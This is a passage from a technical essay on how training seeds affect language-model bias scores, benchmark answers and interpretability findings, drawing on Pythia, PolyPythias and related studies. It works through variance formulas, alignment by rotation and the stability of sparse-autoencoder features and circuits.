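The parent's checkpoints can partly substitute for the control, because they give eleven scores over the stretch of training that a short branch replaces. If the parent's score varies across those checkpoints by as much as the branch differs from the parent, the difference isn't worth interpreting. This applies particularly to CrowS-Pairs, whose scores were noisy over training. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Splitting the sentence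 pairs into random halves and scoring each half would help to decide. If the model is changing, both scores should rise and fall together from checkpoint to checkpoint, whereas noise from individual sentences should affect each half independently.

### Why a shared seed does not pair two full runs

Two full training runs with the same seed are less well matched than a branch and its parent, even though they have the same starting weights, because a difference in recipe affects training from the first batch, when it is most sensitive to small changes.

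In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity, mainly in small image classifiers. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both networks to the end with the same batches, the same random choices and fully repeatable arithmetic. Unchanged copies stayed identical to the original, so any difference at the end came from the small change in weights.

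Their main measure of divergence is the loss barrier. Take the final weights of the two networks, θ and θ′, and mix them in proportions α and 1 − α. The barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two networks' losses:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)].

A barrier near zero suggests that both training runs reached the same region of good solutions, while a high barrier means that the networks lie in different regions, even if they are equally accurate.

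Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was smaller than ordinary hardware noise. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the network's initial weights, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using wider, shallower networks made early training more stable, but even together they did not remove the effect.

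The networks also differed in more than the order of their neurons. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it computes, so equivalent networks may look different. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the neurons before measuring the barrier, but it remained just as high. The networks' internal representations differed as well.

Training two Pythia models from the same seed on different corpora disturbs training much more than altering a single weight does, and the disturbance begins at the first step. The two 2.8B models are consistent with this, since their final weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 even though they probably shared both their starting weights and their training text.

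A pronoun branch splits off after 79 or 93 per cent of training. Image classifiers were stable at that point, but it's less certain that language models are. Kwok and colleagues tested language models only during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a specific task, and found that longer pretraining sometimes made them less stable. They also disturbed training only once, while altered pronouns keep pushing the branch away from its parent at every step. Even two networks with no barrier between them can answer individual questions differently, so a low barrier doesn't guarantee similar bias scores.

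### How much a shared history removes

For a particular measurement, the benefit of branching depends on the correlation between the two scores. Let A be the branch's score and B the parent's. Suppose that both have a seed standard deviation of σ, and that ρ is the correlation between them when someone repeats the whole exercise, parent and branch, with new seeds. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

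The later the split, the closer ρ should be to 1 and the less seed noise remains in the difference.

The table uses σ = 0.15, the rough figure for BERT's gender-bias score, and the correlations are illustrative. The last column, 1/(1 − ρ), is the number of separately seeded runs each arm would need for the same precision.

| Comparison | ρ | Standard deviation of A − B | Equivalent separate runs per arm |
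|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs with different seeds | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Early branch and its parent | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| Late branch and its parent | 0.9 | 0.07 | 10 |

The average drop in the BERT branches was 0.16. In a single pair, a drop of that size would be smaller than the typical chance difference for the early branch, but more than twice the typical chance difference for the late one. Two full runs that share a seed probably belong near the top of the table.

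Estimating ρ requires several parents, each with its own branch. Sellam and colleagues have 25 such pairs. Biderman and colleagues have only one parent per size, so it is reasonable to expect a low σ for their comparison, but they could not check this. The formula also assumes that the intervention leaves σ unchanged, which may be wrong. In the BERT experiment, the branches' scores covered a narrower range than the parents'. With unequal standard deviations, the variance becomes σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

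### Altered pronouns in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the pronoun experiment with a design that avoids several of the problems above. They used the 1B and 7B models of OLMo 2 and altered the text much earlier in training, between steps 5,500 and 6,000 for the 1B model and between steps 2,000 and 2,150 for the 7B model. To get closely spaced checkpoints for the 1B model, they first retrained it from scratch for 10,000 steps.

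They used a version of WinoBias closer to the original. One of its sentences describes a developer who argued with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model must choose which of the two the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as accuracy on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on the anti-stereotypical ones. Since the model chooses between two professions, a general preference for the word "her" doesn't favour either answer.

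The researchers selected the pairs, out of the benchmark's 783, in which the model got the pro-stereotypical version right and the other wrong. They searched the training text for documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs and changed the stereotypical pronouns. One intervention made these pronouns feminine in documents about stereotypically male professions, and the other made them masculine in documents about stereotypically female professions. The researchers used a grammatical parser to choose between "her" and "hers".

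| Model | Bias targeted | Sentence pairs selected | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Towards men | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Towards women | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Towards men | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Towards women | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

They ran each condition three times, including the unaltered one. The bias measure fell in all four cases. The unaltered reruns are essential because the selected pairs start with the largest possible bias and would move towards a lower score even without new pronouns. The measure also fell whether the new pronouns were feminine or masculine, which is hard to explain by one pronoun becoming more common. This makes it more plausible that altered pronouns can weaken an association between gender and occupation, as Biderman and colleagues concluded from weaker evidence.

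The document matching was rough because a document counted if it contained a profession and a pronoun anywhere, even if the pronoun referred to someone else. Some changes were therefore irrelevant to the stereotype, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller. The 7B results also depend on only 18 sentence pairs, so a single changed answer moves the bias measure by 5.6 percentage points.

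Nadkarni and colleagues say that their results corroborate the Pythia experiment in a newer model family and at an intermediate stage of training. Their results do match the direction of the effect on WinoBias, but other parts of the Pythia result remain untested. They did not use CrowS-Pairs, and they measured bias immediately after training on the altered text, so the effect might fade over the rest of training. The trend with model size was also reversed, with a larger reduction in the 1B model than in the 7B one. This doesn't directly contradict Biderman and colleagues, because the 1B model trained on altered text for more than three times as many steps as the 7B model and at a different stage.

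The three runs per condition are also repeats from a single checkpoint, so their spread is smaller than the variation that matters for the recurrence claim. Suppose that parents trained with different seeds respond differently to the same pronoun change, with a standard deviation of τ, and that reruns from one checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of s. With k altered and k unaltered branches from one parent, the variance of the estimated effect is

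τ² + 2s²/k.

Adding branches shrinks only the second term. If τ is 0.05 and s is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.053 with three branches per condition and 0.050 with a hundred. Three different parents with one altered and one unaltered branch each, still six branches in total, would lower it to 0.033, but someone would first have to train the additional parents.

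## How much the seed alone changes a model's behaviour

Measuring σ requires training the same recipe several times. Van der Wal and colleagues did this for Pythia's standard recipe in PolyPythias, which has ten runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters).

Earlier suites covered fewer model sizes. MultiBERTs has only one. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues released ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes, 124M and 355M parameters. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but their checkpoints were still private when PolyPythias came out.

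### What a new seed changes

A new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the documents, and how Pythia's software packs the documents into sequences. The software joins the shuffled documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, so a different order moves the cuts. An article that fits inside one sequence in one run may be split across two in another, and the model then has to predict the second part without seeing the first. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" instead of data order.

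A new seed probably also changes which documents the model is trained on. Training covers only about 90 per cent of the standard Pile. If the shuffle determines which tenth is left out, about 9 per cent of the corpus appears in the first of two runs but not the second, and another 9 per cent in the second but not the first. Anyone using a same-recipe pair to check a membership test should look up the documents in both runs' data orders, which van der Wal and colleagues released for every seed.

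The six extra 160M runs from van der Wal and colleagues separate the two sources of randomness, starting weights and data order. Evidence from another model suggests that either source is enough to produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss across five 300M models in each of three conditions: 0.0082 when both sources varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. With five runs per condition, each figure is uncertain by roughly a third, so the results don't show which source matters more. But fixing only one of them is not a reliable way to make runs comparable.

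### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, every model did about as well as guessing. The other four cover science questions, physical common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. On these, models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, except for two runs at 410M.

The individual answers varied much more. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for chance:

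κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model chooses each option. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. κ between each new run and the original settled near 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each:

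| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 500 | 100 |
| Model A wrong | 100 | 300, with the same wrong answer on 125 |

Both models score 60 per cent. They agree on 625 of the 1,000 questions, and if each uses the four options equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so κ is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A detector that counted changed answers would count 375 differences between these models, even though they differ only in their seed.

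The example also shows why average accuracy can be steady. Exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of the 1,000 questions. If each model is equally likely to be the right one, independently for each question, the gap in accuracy has a standard deviation of √200 / 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. With the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 0.45 points on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and 4.5 points on one of 100.

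Longer benchmarks help less if a seed makes a model slightly better or worse on benchmarks in general, and there is some evidence that it does. Van der Wal and colleagues scaled scores on each of the four informative benchmarks to have a variance of 1 across seeds, then averaged them. If the benchmarks were independent, the average would have a variance of about 0.25. At the four smaller model sizes, the variance was between 0.58 and 0.84, so a run that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

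Agreement peaked earlier, at a κ of about 0.7 near step 1,000. The researchers attribute this to all the models starting out with the same wrong answers, so high agreement early in training doesn't show that the models have learned the same things. At 14M and 31M parameters, the original run apparently used the deduplicated Pile, so agreement with it reflects a change of data as well as seed.

### Gender-bias scores

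Scores for gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured bias with the gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs and a second test, Simple Co-occurrence Bias, which checks whether a model prefers words such as "man" or "woman" after short prompts. They suspect the tests are unreliable because they have too few questions or poor ones, and doubt that the models differ that much in bias.

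That may be right, and the arithmetic above shows how a short test turns scattered changes in answers into a large change in score. The score is equally uninformative either way for someone comparing two single runs, but the remedy depends on the cause. More and better questions will reduce σ if the variation comes from the test, whereas only more runs will help if the models themselves differ.

The models did share one pattern across seeds, a strong preference for male words that developed suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, as they began to learn grammatical gender agreement. Because this happened repeatedly under one recipe, it is a much better candidate for a property caused by training than any single run's bias score.

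### The two outliers at 410M

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. They were also the only runs that van der Wal and colleagues flagged for having a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size.

Seed 4 did worse than seed 3. The researchers report a value for each 410M run from a regression that predicts its average accuracy. They call these values coefficients, but each set sums to about zero and the values behave like fitted scores. If they are fitted scores, seed 4 ended about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and seed 3 only about 0.6. With ten runs, one very poor result inflates the standard deviation and makes a second poor result look ordinary. The loss spikes are stronger evidence against seed 3 than its final accuracy.

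Van der Wal and colleagues drew training maps to see how these runs went wrong. They described each checkpoint with 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a run moves between unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and used it to infer the most likely state of every checkpoint. The model had five states, numbered 0 to 4.

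Stable runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers entered state 2 early and never made the normal move to state 3, in which the weights become smaller and less spread out. They went to state 4 instead, while the singular values of their weight matrices (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions) grew more unequal. Later that inequality collapsed, accuracy dropped sharply, and the runs returned to an earlier state.

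The outliers' maps looked abnormal long before their accuracy suffered, so the maps might give early warning of a failed run. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy, and stopping a bad run at step 120,000 would save only 16 per cent of its compute. The predictor probably needed so many steps because it used only the number of checkpoints a run had spent in each state. Normal runs entered the last state between about step 94,000 and step 114,000, depending on model size, so earlier counts leave out much of what separates a normal run from a failed one.

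With complete runs, the same method explained 99 per cent of the variance in accuracy at 410M. But the regression had only ten runs and four independent counts, so even unrelated numbers would explain about 44 per cent on average. Seed 4 also accounts for about four fifths of the variation, so the result mainly shows that the map distinguishes seed 4 from the other runs. At the smaller sizes, where no run failed, the method explained between 3 and 75 per cent of the variance.

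With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Still, any variant trained only once might be a failed run. The training loss usually shows when a run has failed, so it is worth checking before attributing a strange result to the recipe.

### When runs diverge, and on which words

Benchmarks record only a model's preferred answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that PolyPythias models assign to the next token. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of Pile text, it went through four phases:

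| Steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Every token about equally often |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Common tokens, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that depend on context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Context-dependent tokens, with greater accuracy |

Prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were all improving while growing less alike. The smallest models never reconverged and ended about as different from one another as they had started. The 410M result may overstate the usual divergence, because the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used include the outlier seed 3.

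The seed mattered most for rare tokens and content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare tokens, the models differed more at the end of training than before it began. The models agreed much more on function words such as pronouns and prepositions. A detector that relies on the probabilities of names or technical terms will therefore probably have a larger σ than one that relies on common function words.

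In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated KL divergence from the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 Pile texts. Fully trained 410M models with different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, after excluding seeds 3 and 4, whose loss spikes their method had also detected. Late in training, another 1,000 steps changed a model by only 0.01 to 0.05. Models of different sizes, from 410M to 6.9B, were 0.15 to 1.7 apart. Changing the seed therefore made more difference than 1,000 late training steps, but somewhat less than the smallest divergence between models of different sizes.

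For some abilities, the seed can affect whether a model learns them at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the PolyPythias models a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and checked whether they continued it correctly. All ten seeds at 160M and 410M learned to do this, though at different points in training. At smaller sizes, only some seeds learned it.

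A mean and a standard deviation describe results badly when some seeds learn a skill and others don't. If half the seeds score 1 and half score 0, the average is 0.5 although no model scores near that, and two runs of the same recipe will disagree completely half the time. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this split into two groups on several kinds of task, including multiple-choice questions, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). When a variant has a skill that its baseline lacks, the cause may therefore be the seed and not the documented change.

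### Evidence from larger models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 1 to 3 on most similar benchmarks. They varied more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer, by up to 9 points on FDA, a test of extracting information from documents. The scores still varied a lot when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, were relatively steady, as was perplexity on Wikipedia text.

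If scores follow a bell curve, eight runs span about 2.8 standard deviations on average. The largest swings then imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points for LAMBADA and 3.2 for FDA, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by 2.0 points on LAMBADA and 4.5 on FDA. Many published improvements at this scale are no larger than these differences.

Three-seed results for 3B models from September 2026 were more mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves later training on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. They trained most models once but repeated one comparison with three seeds per arm, averaging each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

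| Measure | Score without warm-up, by seed | Change with warm-up, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 54.3, 54.0, 54.5 | +1.9, +1.9, +1.7 |
| OpenBookQA, one of the ten | 32.0, 33.4, 34.0 | +1.9, +0.2, 0.0 |
| BLiMP, a test of grammar | 79.7, 80.2, 81.3 | −0.3, +0.1, +0.9 |

The gain in the average score hardly depends on the seed. On OpenBookQA, however, the first seed alone shows a gain of 1.9 points that almost vanishes with the other two. On BLiMP, even the direction of the effect changes with the seed. The same six models therefore give a convincing result on one measure but no usable result on another.

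### Is pretraining stable or noisy?

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is largely stable, while Allen-Zhu concludes that most differences between architectures at the 1.3B scale cannot be distinguished from noise. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they measured and what they compared it with.

Van der Wal and colleagues mostly studied large effects, such as the improvement from 14M to 410M parameters or from the start of training to the end. A seed difference of a point or two is minor next to those. Allen-Zhu compared architectures whose scores often differ by about two points, so the same variation between seeds is enough to hide which architecture is better. The differences between documented variants tend to be similarly small. For instance, removing duplicates from the Pile had no clear effect on benchmarks at any model size.

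The choice of measure also explains why results differ within a single suite. Averages over many questions are steady across seeds, while individual answers, short bias tests and written answers are not. But some of the variation would remain under any measure, because the models themselves differ. A run with loss spikes produces a worse model, and some small models never learn to continue a repeated sequence.

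A published σ for accuracy can't be used as the σ of a new detector, because the detector's results could vary much more or much less between seeds. Running the detector on the PolyPythias checkpoints for all ten seeds of one size would measure this variation without any training. The same applies to detectors that examine a model's internal features, which may vary between seeds in ways that don't show in its behaviour.

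### What the seeds do not cover

PolyPythias repeats training with different seeds only for models of up to 410M parameters, and only on the data with duplicates. A researcher who uses its σ for the deduplicated models at 70M, 160M and 410M has to assume that removing duplicates doesn't change how much results vary between seeds. No one can check this assumption with the released models.

PolyPythias is a worse match for the released pronoun branches, which also come from a model trained on deduplicated data and, at 1.4B parameters, are more than three times the size of the largest PolyPythias models. A σ estimated from separate full runs probably also overstates the noise between a branch and its parent, because the two share most of their training.

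It is also unclear how σ changes above 410M. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that larger models agree more closely, but the only two failed runs occurred at the largest size. For models that are too expensive to retrain, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that takes less compute, based on how much a score varies across the last few checkpoints of one run. This captures late fluctuations in the score but would miss a skill that the run never acquired, because all those checkpoints would lack it.

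The assumption about deduplication would take the least compute to test. A few more runs of the 14M model on the deduplicated Pile would show whether their σ is similar to that of the nine standard reruns at the same size.

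## How much the seed changes what interpretability tools find

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. Two models trained from the same recipe can have the same benchmark scores but give very different results when analysed with such a tool, partly because their training seeds produced different models. Many tools also have their own seed, because researchers train them on a model's activations from random starting values. That seed would make the results vary even if someone analysed the same model twice.

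### The detector's own seed

Sparse autoencoders vary a lot with their own seed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z + c.

Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all contain legal citations.

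In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features and was trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features had a counterpart under another seed. If a researcher trained one such autoencoder on a baseline model and another, with a different seed, on a variant, about 90,000 of the variant's features could be missing from the baseline even if the two models were identical.

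The exact percentage depends on the type of autoencoder, its size and the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders that use a penalty to keep z sparse than between TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of its largest entries. In a blog post, EleutherAI describes a smaller test on one layer of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features. An algorithm paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. A pair counted as shared if the similarity exceeded 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. 53 per cent of the features were shared, and this percentage fell as the dictionaries grew.

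Some features recur much more reliably than others. When EleutherAI compared two autoencoders, 47 per cent of the first one's features had no counterpart in the second. When it added a third, 35 per cent still had no counterpart in either of the others. If every feature had the same independent chance of recurring, that share would have fallen to about 22 per cent. Features that were active more often were more likely to recur. Many features that appeared under only one seed were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

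Two dictionaries can also divide up the same information differently. One might have a single feature for months, while another has a separate feature for each month. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders can recover the same subspace, meaning the same directions taken together, without recovering the same individual features. Even features with matching directions may behave differently. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the values in z often change between seeds even where the dictionary looks fairly stable.

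Fixing the autoencoder's seed makes a result repeatable, but another seed might still give a different result. It is better to measure the two kinds of variation separately. Let σ_m be the standard deviation due to the model's seed and σ_d the standard deviation due to the detector's seed. If a researcher fits k detectors to each of n training runs and averages the scores, the variance of the average is

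σ_m²/n + σ_d²/(nk).

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs (σ_m) and 4 points between detectors on the same run (σ_d). The result from one detector on one run then has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging sixteen detectors on that run reduces it to 3.2, while averaging four runs with one detector each reduces it to 2.5. Extra detectors take far less compute than extra training runs, but with only one run they cannot bring the standard deviation below 3 points.

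### Why raw directions differ between models

Even a detector with no randomness of its own can report large differences between two runs of the same recipe, because each run chooses its own internal coordinates. Suppose two models use two-dimensional activations to record whether a word is plural and whether it is a verb:

| | Direction for "plural" | Direction for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
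| Model B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Model B's directions are model A's rotated by 53 degrees. If the weights that read them are rotated by the same amount, the two models give identical outputs, but their "plural" directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. A probe built to detect plurals in model A by reading the first coordinate would score model B's plurals 0.6 and its verbs −0.8.

Unrelated directions are closer to perpendicular in spaces with more dimensions. In Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activation space, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. If each run has its own unrelated coordinates, comparing raw directions between runs gives a similarity near zero whether or not the recipes match.

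Alignment by rotation removes this arbitrary difference. The researcher runs the same text through both models and puts the activations in two tables, X_A and X_B, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes method then finds the rotation R, possibly including a reflection, that makes X_B R as close as possible to X_A. The solution comes from a standard matrix factorisation:

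X_BᵀX_A = UΣVᵀ, so R = UVᵀ.

In the example, R turns (0.6, 0.8) back into (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) back into (0, 1). Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't remove every difference. If model B's two directions were only 30 degrees apart, no rotation would make them match model A's.

Rotation is a suitable way to align two models' residual streams, the vectors that each layer reads and adds to. Inside a feedforward layer, the model applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would generally change what the layer computes. The right way to align neurons is a permutation, which only reorders them. Kwok and colleagues used one before measuring loss barriers. For example, if three neurons have values of 2, 0 and 5 in one model and 5, 2 and 0 in the other, and the same pattern holds on other text, reordering the neurons makes them match.

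A 512-dimensional rotation has 130,816 adjustable quantities, so it should be fitted on one set of texts and tested on another.

### Nine seeds of Pythia-70M

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how well activations align across the nine Pythia-70M reruns from PolyPythias. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one run's residual stream and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. From the third layer on, the reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. With a rotation fitted to each pair of models, the reconstructions explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The fitted rotations were as far from the identity as random rotations.

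McCann concludes that independently trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. His results support the rotation better than they support shared features. Even after rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Good reconstruction is also a weak test of shared features. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained only slightly more, 98 to 99 per cent, in rotated activations from another seed.

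Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run and compared their raw directions, at least 99 per cent of the features in intermediate layers had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average was above 0.9. He infers that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But decoder directions belong to the same space as the activations, so a random rotation should have scrambled them too. The directions may match because the autoencoders began with the same random dictionary and changed little during training. Until someone checks this, the failure of the raw transfer is the more dependable result.

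How much coordinates affect a comparison also depends on whether the models share starting weights. McCann trained an autoencoder on step 3,000 of one Pythia-70M run and applied it to step 143,000 of the same run. The autoencoder failed there too, but the fitted rotation was only about half as large as between seeds, so the model had kept some of its original coordinates. In his small model, an autoencoder trained at step 30,000 still explained 90 to 95 per cent of the variance at step 58,000 without any rotation. A late branch, such as one with altered pronouns, may therefore be close enough to its parent for a direct comparison.

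Pythia and its deduplicated copy appear to share their starting weights, but most pairs of PolyPythias runs do not. In raw coordinates, two standard runs could therefore look less alike than a standard and a deduplicated model, and a real effect of deduplication could seem smaller than seed noise. The 160M runs that vary only the data order are a closer match when choosing same-recipe pairs for this comparison.

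### What probes can read out

Rotation is much less of a problem for probes, because researchers usually train a new probe on each model. If a direction works in one model, the rotated direction works just as well in the other, and training can find it.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. They penalised complexity during training to keep the probes from fitting labels to random activations. They measured how accurately each probe predicted the labels and how compactly the probe and its errors could be described. A compact description suggests that the information is easy to extract. Both measures were similar across seeds at every model size.

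Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but their probes only show that similar information is available. They also measured the angles between the subspaces that probes use at successive checkpoints of the same run, and these fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. This shows that each model's subspaces become more stable, but they did not measure angles between runs with different seeds, so each seed could still settle on different directions.

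### Attention heads across retrained models

An attention head lets a model use information from earlier tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and those before it. The table of weights has the same rows and columns in every model that splits text into the same tokens, so researchers can compare heads across models without aligning the models' internal coordinates.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained about 1,200 small models for such a comparison. They used 26 designs with between two and twelve layers, each with 50 seeds, except for the two twelve-layer designs, which had five. They ran 100 prompts through the models and calculated the cosine similarity between heads' attention tables. The stability of a head h is

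S(h) = average over reruns of [highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer].

Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so each is compared with its best match. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly.

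A stability of 0.70 is an average similarity, not the share of heads that recur, and it depends partly on how distinctive the heads are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so several heads may be good matches, while middle-layer heads are more unusual. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop may be arithmetic, because the first token can attend only to itself. That row of the table is therefore the same for every head, and one row counts for more in a short prompt. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token have a similarity of 0.2 on five tokens but 0.02 on fifty.

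Attention heads in the deeper models were more stable across seeds when trained with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, although perplexity hardly changed. The standard deviation across seeds measured for heads with one optimiser may therefore not apply to another, even if the models perform equally well.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. They measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares how similar two models' activations are on the same inputs, ignoring rotation. This fits McCann's finding that rotation accounts for much of the difference between runs. But the scores for heads come from a different measure, so the size of the gap between the heads and the residual stream has no clear meaning.

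### Whether a circuit exists at all

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. One way to test for a circuit is to swap parts of the model's activations between inputs. For example, if a sentence says that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. It might do this by recording which name is repeated. If so, replacing that record with one from a sentence that repeats the other name should change the answer.

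In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for this record in Pythia models. They trained an alignment map, which transforms the activations so that one part should hold the record, and measured how often swapping that part changed the answer as predicted. They repeated the test on five seeds of Pythia-410M. With a flexible, non-linear map, the swaps worked perfectly in three of the five trained models. Of the other two, seed 4 never learned the task, and seed 3 learned it but the researchers could not find a map that worked.

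Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map poorly for seed 3. But seeds 3 and 4 are the two 410M runs with loss spikes, so the seed 3 model itself may be unusual. Both outliers were among the five seeds tested, so this sample probably overstates how often the test fails.

The same flexible maps also reached nearly perfect scores on untrained models, which can't do the task. Training cannot have caused a property that a detector finds before training, however consistently that property recurs across seeds. When Sutter and colleagues used different names to train and test the map, it failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Pythia's step-0 checkpoints allow the same check for other detectors with little extra work.

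A circuit's list of components can also change when the model stays the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selected circuits in Gemma-2-2B for toxic text and for sycophancy, using two random samples of examples. The overlap in connections (the number shared divided by the number found in either circuit) was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering directions calculated by averaging over each circuit were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

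Better methods can reduce the variation between detector seeds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 between circuits found in an image classifier with 40 detector seeds. That makes the description of one trained network more reliable, but another network trained with the same recipe might still have a different circuit.

### In what respects a finding can generalise

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. They can do the same job (functional), appear at the same point in training (developmental), occupy a similar layer (positional), connect to other components in the same way (relational), or correspond to a similar region of the weights or activations (configurational). Trott considers a shared function the minimum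 for calling two circuits the same. The other correspondences make the claim more specific and may strengthen it.

He tested two of them on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads emerged at about step 1,000 in every case, but their position varied. In the 14M models, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. The strength of this attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size. This is weak evidence of similarity between seeds, because the correlation was 0.95 even between models of different sizes, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

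A detector's report should therefore be no more specific than the evidence across seeds supports. "Layer 3, head 2 does this" applies to one checkpoint, whereas "a head that does this forms by step 2,000" can be tested on other runs. The table gives a suitable comparison for each kind of finding.

| Finding | Does it survive a new seed? | How to compare two models |
|---|---|---|
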